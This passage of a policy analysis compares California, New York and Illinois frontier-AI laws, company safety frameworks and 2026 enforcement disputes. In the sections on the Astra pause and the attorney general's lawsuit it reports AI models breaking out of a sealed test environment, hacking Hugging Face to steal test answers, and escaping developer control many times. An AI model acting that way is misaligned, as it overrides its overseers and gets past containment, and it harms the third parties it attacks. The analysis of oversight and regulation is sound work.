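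The penalty clauses would not take Kestrel off the market. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both leave duties and remedies under other laws in place, and a broken promise might have consequences under those laws. IAPP's *With SB 53, California puts AI disclosure requirements on the map* reports a commentator's view that consumers could use companies' disclosures as evidence of unfair or deceptive trade practices. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act settles whether a court hearing such a claim could stop a release.

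### Amending the framework first

The company can avoid breaking its promise by changing the framework before it releases Kestrel. Both laws require the framework to describe how the company updates it, so the company would have to follow any procedure it had set. It would then adopt the new version in writing and publish it with a justification. Neither law requires state approval or a waiting period, so the company could publish the new framework and release Kestrel on the same day.

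It is less clear whether the company could release Kestrel before publishing the change. Both laws allow 30 days for publication. If the company deleted the rule on 1 March, released Kestrel on 2 March and published the new framework on 31 March, it could argue that it followed the framework in force on the day of release and met the publication deadline.

The attorney general could reply that the company must comply with the framework it publishes, because the same sentence of the law requires both publication and compliance. For most of March, the company's website would also have displayed a safety promise that no longer applied, which might be a misleading statement. The attorney general seems to have the better argument, since otherwise a company could secretly drop a promise just before breaking it. But the wording does not settle the question, and a careful company would publish the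 change before acting on it.

A company cannot use the 30 days to correct a breach. If it released Kestrel on 2 March and deleted the rule on 3 March, it would still have broken the framework in force at release.

Neither law requires a notice period, but a company could make its promise harder to withdraw by including one in its framework. If it promised 60 days' public notice before weakening any release rule, weakening one sooner would be a violation. It could probably still remove the notice requirement by giving 60 days' notice of that change.

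The company might be able to raise the threshold at which the release rule applies instead of deleting the rule. Zhu gives an example from Google DeepMind, which had set one threshold at a model that accelerated research and development substantially, "e.g. 2x", compared with 2020–2024. The next version compared progress with "historical rates" and gave no figure, while the company described its capability levels as "sharpened" in the announcement.

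Changes like this are easy to miss because companies must justify a material modification but do not have to list what they changed. Neither law defines "material modification". Deleting a rule about biological weapons would probably attract attention, but a company might be able to reword a threshold unnoticed. Zhu compared successive versions of frameworks from seven developers and found that 75% of material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Where companies had published an account of the revision, 64% of material changes were not clear from it, or 30% if a general mention of the subject is enough. The exact percentages are uncertain because language models did much of the coding and no second person checked it independently.

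Under SB 1047, the company could also have amended its protocol and published the change within 30 days. An unreasonably risky release would still have been unlawful, because the bill banned such releases whatever the protocol said. Under the enacted laws, once the company removes its promise, no legal condition depends on Kestrel's test results.

### If the framework has no such rule

In both states, a company may release a model that fails a dangerous-capability test if its own framework doesn't rule out the release and it meets its other duties. The company must have a process for reviewing test results and safeguards before deployment, but it can still decide to release the model, whatever the results.

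Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, read SB 53 as requiring a company to explain in its framework why it believes its safeguards are adequate. The enacted wording, according to AGORA's copy, is weaker because the company must only describe how it approaches "reviewing assessments and adequacy of mitigations" when it decides whether to deploy. It can describe that approach without defending its conclusion about Kestrel.

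New York requires a detailed description, but a company might be able to meet that requirement by describing its meetings, evidence and voting rules in detail without naming any result that would stop a release. The law's wording does not clearly prohibit this.

A company could therefore break the law by releasing a model it had promised not to release, even if a competitor that had made no such promise could legally release the same model.

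### The five texts compared

| Text | Type of condition on release | Decision-maker | Role of test results | State's remedy before harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, April 2024 | Reasonable safeguards and no unreasonable remaining risk | Company, then a court if the state sues | A good result earns an exemption; a bad one leaves the full duties in place | Injunction or deletion if the threat is imminent; unclear for penalties and shutdown orders |
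| SB 1047 as passed | Ban on unreasonably risky releases, plus reasonable care over safeguards | Company, then a court if the state sues | Evidence of the risk, reported to the attorney general | Injunction; penalty only if the threat is imminent |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 | Ban on unreasonably risky releases, plus appropriate safeguards | Company, then a court if the state sues | Evidence of the risk, kept by the company | Injunction and penalty |
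| SB 53 | Publication of a report, plus any condition in the company's own framework | Company; a court can enforce the framework | Published in summary; can block release only if the framework says so | Penalty for breach of a listed duty; no express injunction power |
| Final RAISE Act | Same as SB 53, plus a disclosure statement and payment of costs | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53, plus $1,000 a day for failing to file |

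## Have the published frameworks constrained developers in practice?

Published frameworks have probably constrained developers a little, but there is hardly any evidence that SB 53 caused this. In the eleven months after the law took effect on 1 January 2026, OpenAI reported pausing some work on a dangerous model, in line with a policy that predated the law. In the same period, a watchdog twice accused OpenAI of breaking its own rules, and Anthropic dropped its best-known promise. By early December, California appeared to have imposed no penalties under SB 53.

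### What the companies had promised

The five companies SB 53 covered when Newsom signed it (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI) had already published safety frameworks, so the existence of those frameworks is not evidence that the law worked. Regulation did lead Anthropic to write a separate Frontier Compliance Framework and OpenAI to publish a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes the OpenAI document as the one SB 53 requires. That document uses the same four risk categories as the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, so SB 53 may not have been the only reason OpenAI published it.

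OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework has two danger levels, "High" and "Critical". *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a model rated High needs safeguards including tighter security and protection against misuse. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security standards for that level. Under the newer Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI instead assigns each model a risk tier from one to three in each category, and each tier has its own safeguards.

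Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy defined a series of these levels and the safeguards each one required.

Both companies had named a point at which they would stop work, but neither had ruled out releasing a model with a particular capability once its safeguards were good enough. Each company decided for itself when a model had reached that point and when its safeguards were adequate.

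### How the frameworks scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* dates from December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, so it is best read as a baseline. In it, researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria that they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company and criterion, they gave a score, supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

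Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The researchers also calculated the score of a hypothetical company that adopted the best practice among the twelve companies on each criterion.

| Area | Median company | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governing risk management | 20% | 75% |
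| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, since the nuclear industry has had decades to develop its methods. But that doesn't explain the gap between the two columns, because each promise counted in the second column had already been made by at least one AI company. The gap is widest in governance, where companies could copy established practice without new science. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

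The scores measure what companies promised in writing, and the researchers warn that practice may differ. A company could do careful work it never described, or neglect work it promised. The scoring also involved some subjective judgment.

The wording matters more for enforcement than the total score does. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps, including pausing development. An attorney general would struggle to prove that a company had broken a promise to consider something. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. Several measured risk relative to their competitors, which could let the whole industry lower its standards.

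The researchers also found that safeguards against losing control of a model were badly underdeveloped, with companies mostly describing research they hoped to do. Seven months later, OpenAI lost control of its agents in the Hugging Face incident.

Zhu's comparison of successive frameworks gives little reason to expect much better scores now. Scoring the 2026 versions on the SaferAI criteria would test fairly directly whether SB 53 has made companies' promises more precise.

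### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity. OpenAI acknowledged in its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold, but it activated the associated safeguards.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for protections against a model deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these protections and so had broken SB 53.

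In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the framework required these protections only if a model combined High cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability, based on indirect tests and its own experts' judgment. It also said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

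The Midas Project answered that OpenAI therefore couldn't show the model lacked it, and pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led benchmarks for autonomous work. Nathan Calvin, by then general counsel of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, thought the wording was clear and OpenAI should have followed its plan or changed it before the release.

Calvin's second point is hard to rebut. OpenAI published its interpretation in the safety report for the same model whose compliance depended on it. It could have amended the framework beforehand with almost no effort.

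A court case would still have been difficult for the state. On OpenAI's reading, the attorney general would have had to prove that the model had long-range autonomy, using evidence held mostly by OpenAI and tests that the company considered inconclusive. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No public action on the complaint appears to have followed.

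### The pause on Astra

In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a sealed test environment and hacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. One was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a more capable, unreleased model.

Several safety experts told Nolan that the models seemed to have reached Critical and that OpenAI should therefore have halted their development. A model counts as Critical if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, thought a plain reading of this definition covered the attack. But he noted that it refers to flaws "of all severity levels", which might let OpenAI argue that the models had not exploited a severe enough one. OpenAI did not say whether the models were Critical but promised a technical report after its review.

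In August, OpenAI announced that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached its Critical threshold for cyberattacks. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company paused some internal work on Astra until it could add stronger security controls. OpenAI released the model with the Critical rating in early September, as GPT-6 Astra.

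OpenAI's pause is the best evidence that a framework changed a developer's conduct. OpenAI said that stronger security for training and testing models had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". But the only account of the pause is OpenAI's own, and it describes pausing "some" internal work, which is less than halting development. OpenAI's rule required a halt only until it had specified its Critical safeguards, and outsiders can't tell whether it had already done so or did less than it had promised.

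The evidence that SB 53 caused the pause is much weaker. OpenAI had made the promise before the law existed, and its models had just attacked another company in an internationally reported incident. A maximum penalty of $1 million is unlikely to have mattered much compared with either the reputational damage or the cost of the delay. Companies had also taken similar precautions before the law, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.

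OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law. It wanted the state to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to improve their cybersecurity throughout development. SB 53 leaves these precautions to each company. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI software company AI Squared, warned that the proposed rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, though he accepted that they might also be necessary.

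### The missing risk tiers

In September, the Midas Project published a second analysis, alleging that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. The analysis concerned the risk tiers in the Frontier Governance Framework. Forlini found none of these tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. The cards also had no sections for the framework's four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

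OpenAI had evaluated the models under its Preparedness Framework instead. The company told Forlini that this framework remained the foundation of its approach, that the newer document explained how its practices matched particular regulations, and that it was "confident" it had complied with SB 53. But the Midas Project pointed out that the Preparedness Framework has no category for loss of control, the danger the Hugging Face incident had just made obvious.

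This complaint looks stronger than the one in February because it depends less on an ambiguous phrase. If OpenAI never assigned the tiers, it seems to have broken its own framework. If it assigned them privately, it still had to summarise the assessments and their results in its transparency reports. OpenAI's best defence is probably that its other evaluations covered the same risks under different names. That might work for cyberattacks, but it seems unlikely to work for loss of control.

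Three violations would cost OpenAI at most $3 million. The complaint also shows a modest benefit of compulsory publication, because a small nonprofit could find a gap between a company's promises and its reports. The nonprofit could have looked for such a gap before 2026, but it would not have been a possible violation of state law.

### The attorney general's lawsuit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, but mainly under older laws. He had announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

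The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws on its first page, not SB 53. It alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, failed to follow its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight of AI*).

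The older laws have a practical advantage for the state because it wants a court to order OpenAI to stop dangerous testing, and SB 53 gives the attorney general no express power to seek such an order. The unfair competition law also covers misleading statements, so a company's published assurances can be used as evidence against it. Safety documents might therefore matter more in consumer protection cases than under SB 53, which requires them.

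The complaint also shows that the state had learned little from routine disclosure. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Even after issuing subpoenas, the state says, it received mostly public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If that is accurate, a state prosecutor with a subpoena could not establish how often a developer's precautions had failed, and a member of the public could not have done so by reading a framework.

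Four days earlier, four nonprofit groups had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same unfair competition law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that none of the companies has a realistic plan to prevent harm, though the companies had been publishing plans for years. Only the attorney general can seek SB 53's penalties, but Wilson Sonsini notes that California's law, unlike New York's, does not expressly disclaim private enforcement.

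### Anthropic rewrites its own rule

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 did. In that version, the company dropped its promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models.

Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports blunter reasons, including one executive's comment to *TIME* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead". A board member wrote that the company preferred to respond flexibly rather than bind itself in advance.

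The argument about competitors has some merit, because the world may be no safer if a careful developer stops and a less careful one takes its place. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023. The board member's comparison to Ulysses also fits the critics' case better. Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could not give in to the Sirens, which would not have worked if he could have untied himself.

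According to thezvi's newsletter post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. Some concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything, and others asked why a competitor should keep a promise that Anthropic could not. Technically, Anthropic had amended its policy, which had always allowed for updates, but that offers little reassurance to anyone who had relied on the promise to pause.

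Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes some things the law doesn't require: a safety roadmap, risk reports and rules for external review of those reports, including when reviewers get access and what they must cover. A detailed report that outsiders have checked could be more useful than a promise the company was never going to keep, but the policy doesn't commit Anthropic to stopping if the report is alarming.

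SB 53 did not prevent or delay Anthropic's change to its policy. The law may not have covered the policy, which Anthropic calls voluntary. If it did, Anthropic met the publication rule by releasing the new version and its reasons for the change on the day the policy took effect. The company had been publishing new versions since 2023, so the law did not cause that disclosure either.

By 26 May, Anthropic had published three more versions, each with a marked-up copy showing the changes. SB 53 does not require these copies.

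The executives' explanation also points to a weakness in SB 53, which holds each company only to its own promises. A developer worried about falling behind therefore has an incentive to loosen its framework. A duty to pause that applied to every developer would have removed most of that incentive.

### What an Illinois auditor will check

California's legislators dropped compulsory audits from SB 53, but by July 2026 Illinois had enacted a law that requires them, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (summarised in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*). The Illinois law otherwise has much the same parts as SB 53.

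From 1 January 2028, each large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year. A company that crosses the revenue or compute threshold after that date has 90 days before the duty begins.

Under the Illinois act, the auditor will check compliance, not whether a model is safe. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the audit covers the developer's internal controls and its compliance with the act's obligations, while Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* and Wilson Sonsini refer only to the act's framework requirements. On Skadden's broader reading, an auditor might also check whether a company had reported its incidents. The auditor does not certify that a model's remaining risk is acceptable on either reading, so a company with a lax framework could pass every year.

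Auditors will at least be able to see material that outsiders can't, because the developer must give them everything they reasonably need, including the unredacted versions of documents it has published. DLA Piper (2026) adds that the law has rules on auditors' independence and experience, and that developers must keep each unredacted report for as long as they deploy a frontier model and for five years afterwards.

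An auditor with this access could have established whether OpenAI had assigned the missing risk tiers, which safeguards GPT-5.3-Codex actually had, and how much work on Astra stopped in August. The dispute about the ambiguous wording would have been harder to settle, because an auditor has to apply the framework as the company wrote it. But an auditor who kept finding the same rule unclear could press the company to rewrite it before the next release.

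An audit would not have held Anthropic to its promise to pause, because once the company had changed its policy, an auditor would have checked its conduct against the new version. Annual audits also come too late to stop most releases. OpenAI released Astra within about a month of announcing the model's Critical rating.

Compulsory audits may spread beyond Illinois. According to DLA Piper, a bipartisan draft in Congress, the "Great American AI Act", would have the federal government license and oversee the organisations that audit large developers. This oversight would address the worry that auditors go easy on the companies that hire them, though developers would still choose and hire their own auditors. There will be no evidence from Illinois on how well compulsory audits work until 2028 at the earliest.

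## Why did published frameworks and incident reports prevail over evaluation gates?

Neither legislature passed an evaluation gate. Both passed bills banning unreasonably risky releases, but the bans did not survive the governors' review. A full explanation must account for why neither bill set a pass mark for evaluations and why both bans failed. Most of the common explanations account for only one of these outcomes.

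The state of the science explains fairly well why the bills set no passing score for evaluations. The bans failed because two governors rejected them. The industry was lobbying against the bills at the time, but it is hard to establish how much the lobbying mattered.

### Immature tests

The view that tests were not ready had respectable support. Bommasani and colleagues thought California should favour rules that would produce more evidence, because the existing evidence was so limited. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited the shortage of evaluators and standards when it proposed to delay SB 53's audits until 2030. A year earlier, the California Chamber of Commerce had called SB 1047's requirements "vague and impractical, if not technically infeasible".

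Legislators acted on such doubts in the summer of 2024, when they dropped the requirement that a developer's protocol identify tests sufficient to show that its model was safe enough. SB 53 never included this requirement.

Lawmakers still saw some value in the tests. In June 2024 the Assembly committee wrote that SB 1047's risk assessments were "not onerous", because they broadly matched national and international guidelines and what developers already claimed to do. In 2025 it called danger thresholds "ubiquitous" among developers and cited Google, whose threshold for cyberattacks was a model that cuts the cost of a high-impact attack by a factor of ten or more. The committee wanted companies to publish such thresholds so that outside experts could test models against them.

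Some of the bills' opponents also wanted the law to rely more on capabilities. Chamber of Progress told the committee that a threshold based on capabilities and uses would work better than one based on cost. The Chamber of Commerce's coalition suggested that the bill could anticipate national or international benchmarks. Both were discussing which models a law should cover, and a test can be good enough for that but not for blocking a release. Still, opponents who consider capabilities the right basis for a law can't easily argue that nobody can measure them.

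The immaturity of the tests therefore explains why no bill set a common pass mark. It is a much weaker explanation for why the bans did not survive, because a court could have considered a weak test alongside other evidence.

### An agency to judge the results

California had no agency with experience testing AI models, and SB 1047 would have had to create one. In the Assembly committee's version, developers' fees would have paid for the Frontier Model Division. A five-member board would have supervised it, with seats reserved for academia, the AI industry and the open-source community. The committee thought a board was necessary because the division would help decide which models the law covered and how strictly auditors checked them.

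Legislators dropped that plan over the summer after Anthropic asked them to abolish the division. SB 53's July 2025 text instead let the attorney general update its definitions, and the Chamber of Commerce's coalition then objected to giving such power to bodies "without subject matter expertise". The objection had some merit, but a legislature can hire experts.

New York's example is strong evidence against the explanation that release bans failed for lack of a specialist agency. The deal that removed the state's ban also created an agency, DIGIT. If the lack of an agency had been the obstacle, creating one should have made the ban easier to keep. Neither state's ban needed a specialist agency, since the attorney general would have enforced it in court with expert witnesses.

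The lack of an agency probably helps explain why nobody seriously proposed a licence, but politics mattered too. The Assembly committee stressed that SB 1047 "does not create a state-sponsored licensing regime for AI", which suggests that even the bill's supporters thought requiring official approval would be a political liability.

### When planning rules suit a problem

The theory of regulation offers a way to check whether frameworks were at least a sensible choice. Coglianese and Lazer compare three kinds of rules: those that require a particular technology, those that require a result and those that require planning. Two conditions determine which is likely to work best:

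- **How costly it is to measure results.** If a regulator can measure the harm, or something closely linked to it, at low cost, it can set a limit and leave the method to the company.
- **How similar the companies are.** If they all work in much the same way and their technology is stable, the regulator can prescribe a method.

Planning rules have the strongest case when results are hard to measure and companies differ from one another or change quickly.

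The measurement condition mostly holds for frontier AI. The harms the laws are meant to prevent are rare, so a regulator cannot count them as it counts food poisoning cases, and capability tests are a disputed substitute. The other condition also holds, even though only a handful of companies train frontier models and they use broadly similar methods. Those methods change every few months, so a required safeguard could be out of date before a court had interpreted it. Companies also differ in whether they publish their models or keep them on their own servers, which changes the safeguards they can use.

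A further requirement is enforcement. Coglianese and Lazer describe a company's choice in two stages. The company first decides whether to plan, weighing the cost of planning, *Cp*, against the payoff it expects from carrying out the plan, *E(M)*. After planning, it learns the actual payoff, *M*, and decides whether to go ahead. Without any law, the company plans if *E(M)* is greater than *Cp*, and carries out the plan if *M* is greater than zero. The state can change these decisions by attaching an expected penalty to not planning (*P1*) or to planning and then not following through (*P2*).

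Frontier developers wrote safety frameworks before any law required them, so they must have thought planning was worthwhile. But when a framework requires a company to delay a profitable model, the company loses money by complying. It will keep its promise only if the expected penalty is larger than that loss.

Suppose that delaying Kestrel, the hypothetical model described earlier, would cost its developer $20 million, net of any benefit to its reputation. California's penalty for one violation is at most $1 million, so in this example the company would break its promise even if it were certain to be caught. SB 1047's maximum penalty of $30 million would have deterred the company if it thought it had more than a two-thirds chance of paying it, although the state would first have had to show harm or an imminent threat.

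Coglianese and Lazer also point out that if the state enforces whatever a company plans, the company has a reason to plan less or to hide what it learns. They conclude that the state must also make the planning transparent, which both enacted laws try to do. Companies have much the same incentive to write vague frameworks under SB 53.

Frontier AI therefore meets the two conditions for choosing planning rules but only weakly meets the requirement for making them work. This supports choosing frameworks over a common pass mark, but it doesn't support weak penalties or removing the bans.

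In food safety, one of the paper's main cases, the US Department of Agriculture requires meat processors to write and follow their own plans, but it also sets limits for *E. coli* and *Salmonella*. A processor that ships contaminated meat can be in violation even though nobody had to approve its plan beforehand. The limits alone would not be enough, because inspectors can test only a few samples and some meat has to ship before the results arrive. SB 1047 and New York's June 2025 bill similarly combined a plan for everyday risks with a ban for the worst ones.

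The food safety case also weakens the argument that an agency's lack of expertise is a reason to prefer plans. The department had inspectors in every plant, but a 2002 federal review found that they typically lacked the expertise to evaluate the plans. An agency that cannot judge a test result may also struggle to judge a safety plan.

This theory is about which rules work, and Coglianese and Lazer assume a government that wants the best result for society. It can show that the states' choice was defensible, but not why they made it.

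### The EU's code of practice

European officials faced the same scientific uncertainty but chose differently. The European Commission published its code of practice for general-purpose AI on 10 July 2025, two days after Wiener added disclosure duties to SB 53. A developer that signs the safety chapter agrees to define measurable risk tiers, based mainly on what its models can do. It must then decide, with a safety margin, whether each serious risk is acceptable, and it may go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model only if they all are. Otherwise, it must add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it.

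The EU's code shows that a government can require more than disclosure even when tests are immature. Because there were no common thresholds, the code requires each developer to set its own and to base its decision to proceed on the result. But it supports the narrower claim that nobody was ready to write a pass mark for all developers, since the EU did not write one either.

The EU's approach has mixed implications for the argument about agencies. The European Commission's AI Office receives developers' frameworks and a report on each model, and it has more staff and authority for this work than either state had in 2025. But the office does not approve models before release. The developer decides first and officials can challenge the decision later, much as a state attorney general could have done under the bans.

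The comparison has limits. A developer can set lenient criteria for itself. Signing the code is also voluntary, and Meta refused, although the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks whether or not they sign. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Kestrel's developer, with $2 billion in revenue, 3% would be $60 million.

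### Federal action in June 2026

The federal government went further than either state. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), an executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare considered the result a licensing system in practice.

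A government can evidently hold back a model before there are agreed public thresholds. This counts against the claim that the state of testing left legislators no choice. It does not show that the tests were good enough, because the administration has not published a standard and outsiders can't tell how far officials relied on test results. An unpublished standard is also much harder for a developer to follow than "unreasonable risk", the phrase that critics of the state bans objected to.

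The episode gives the argument about agencies more support. Federal officials can draw on classified intelligence and national laboratories, and no state can impose export controls. But Congress did not create export controls to judge AI models. The Commerce Department adapted them for that purpose, so legal authority and the willingness to use it seem to have mattered more than having a specialist regulator.

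### Governors and lobbyists

The sponsors of New York's bill blamed industry spending. In Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* (October 2025), Assembly Member Bores compared the industry's tactics to those of tobacco and oil companies and said it wanted to "carpet bomb the legislative process with money". He said he had shown the leading AI companies a draft about a year earlier and a second that December. Some gave detailed comments, but others, particularly Californian venture capital groups, gave none and later paid to fight the bill.

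The best evidence for this explanation is the order of events in New York. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025) describes how industry groups lobbied the legislature and lost, then pressed Hochul to reject the bill. Their arguments to her were largely the same as those they had made to legislators. According to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*, lobbyists then negotiated changes that brought the bill closer to SB 53, arguing that companies needed uniform state rules. Weeks before serious talks began, Transformer had reported that insiders expected a weaker bill rather than a veto.

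Few of the spending totals apply to a single bill, because lobbying reports usually cover everything a company wants from a government. The table includes estimates from the Tech Oversight Project's *Countdown in Sacramento, Big Tech’s Super PAC Surge* and Issue One's *As Washington Debates Major Tech and AI Policy Changes*, by Minkin. Both groups campaign for tighter rules for technology companies.

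| Who and when | Amount | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All lobbying of California's government, 2024 | About $540 million | Hundreds of bills | CalMatters |
| Google in California, July to September 2024 | $10.7 million | More than 30 bills, mostly two on journalism | CalMatters |
| Chamber of Progress and TechNet in Sacramento, first half of 2025 | About $200,000 each | All issues | Tech Oversight Project |
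| American Innovators Network in New York, 2025 | At least $300,000 | AI regulation, including the RAISE Act | Transformer |
| Eight technology companies in Washington, first half of 2025 | $36 million | All federal issues | Minkin |

Google spent nearly 90 times as much in the months when SB 1047 reached the governor as in the same months of 2023. But CalMatters found that $9.75 million of it went to two organisations that advertised against bills requiring technology companies to pay for news, leaving about $950,000 for everything else. Wiener himself said that Google's work against SB 1047 in the Capitol was "not a tidal wave of activity" and took place mostly online.

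OpenAI hired its first Sacramento lobbyist in the spring of 2024, according to KQED's *How California Lawmakers’ AI Bills Could Set a New Code of Conduct*. The hire shows growing interest but is not evidence of influence.

The New York figure relates more directly to the RAISE Act. The American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz backs, signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000. Its Google advertisements against the Act cost almost $60,000 and appeared more than 6 million times. Alphabet and Meta also concentrated their New York spending on bills like this one, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025). These sums are small for the companies involved, but they could still have mattered because lobbyists who lost in the 213-member legislature then had only the governor to persuade.

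The public does not seem to have demanded a weaker law. Transformer cites a poll in which 84% of New Yorkers supported the RAISE Act, though those supporters may have known little about its provisions.

This explanation is seriously incomplete because it establishes who removed the bans but not why. Newsom and Hochul may have needed little persuasion to agree with the industry, and both gave reasons a governor could sincerely hold. Legislators also made some of the cuts themselves. SB 53 never contained a release ban, probably because Wiener had just seen Newsom veto a bill with one, but no record confirms that reason.

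### Federal pressure on the states

In the first half of 2025, Congress considered barring states from regulating AI for ten years. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) describes this as the top priority of companies including Microsoft and Meta. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium For Now* reports opposition from state legislators in all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors. Senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz agreed on a five-year version that spared some state laws, but the deal collapsed during the final votes. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from President Trump's tax bill. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* quotes Senator Maria Cantwell, a co-sponsor of the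 amendment that removed it, as saying that Congress could not "just run over good state consumer protection laws".

Trump then tried to act without Congress. A draft executive order leaked on 20 November and apparently stalled while Congress again failed to pass a moratorium, according to DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025). He signed a version on 11 December. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) presents it as a way to secure American leadership in AI. The order also restricts federal funding, including broadband grants, for states that do not comply with the proposed national policy, according to AGORA's *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*.

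The timing suggests that pressure from the proposed federal moratorium did not defeat the release bans. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 nine months before the Senate voted on the moratorium. New York's legislature passed its ban in June 2025, while the moratorium was still before Congress. Wiener added the disclosure duties to SB 53 a week after the Senate rejected the moratorium, when the federal threat was at its weakest in months.

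Only Hochul's decision overlapped with Trump's order. She may have thought that matching California would answer the complaint about a patchwork of state laws, which DLA Piper identifies as one of the order's main justifications. But choosing a disclosure law offered little protection from a federal challenge, because Trump directed the Commerce Department to look for state laws that might force AI companies to disclose information in breach of the First Amendment. The exceptions listed in Moore & Van Allen's *President Trump Takes Aim at State Artificial Intelligence Regulation with Limited Exceptions* cover child safety, data centres and the state's own use of AI, but not catastrophic risk. Hochul therefore accepted most of the risk of a challenge by signing any version of the bill.

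Bores drew the opposite conclusion, saying in a statement quoted by Axios that he and his allies had defeated an attempt by Trump and his donors to stop the RAISE Act.

### Free speech and other legal risks

The expert group noted that a law that makes companies state facts is safer under the First Amendment than one that makes them give opinions. Two 2024 decisions by the federal appeals court for California made this distinction important. In August, in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the court kept on hold a rule that required online businesses to assess in writing whether their products might harm children. In September, in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, it sided with X against a law that made large social media platforms report how they defined categories such as hate speech. In both cases the court objected that the state was making companies give their views on contested subjects.

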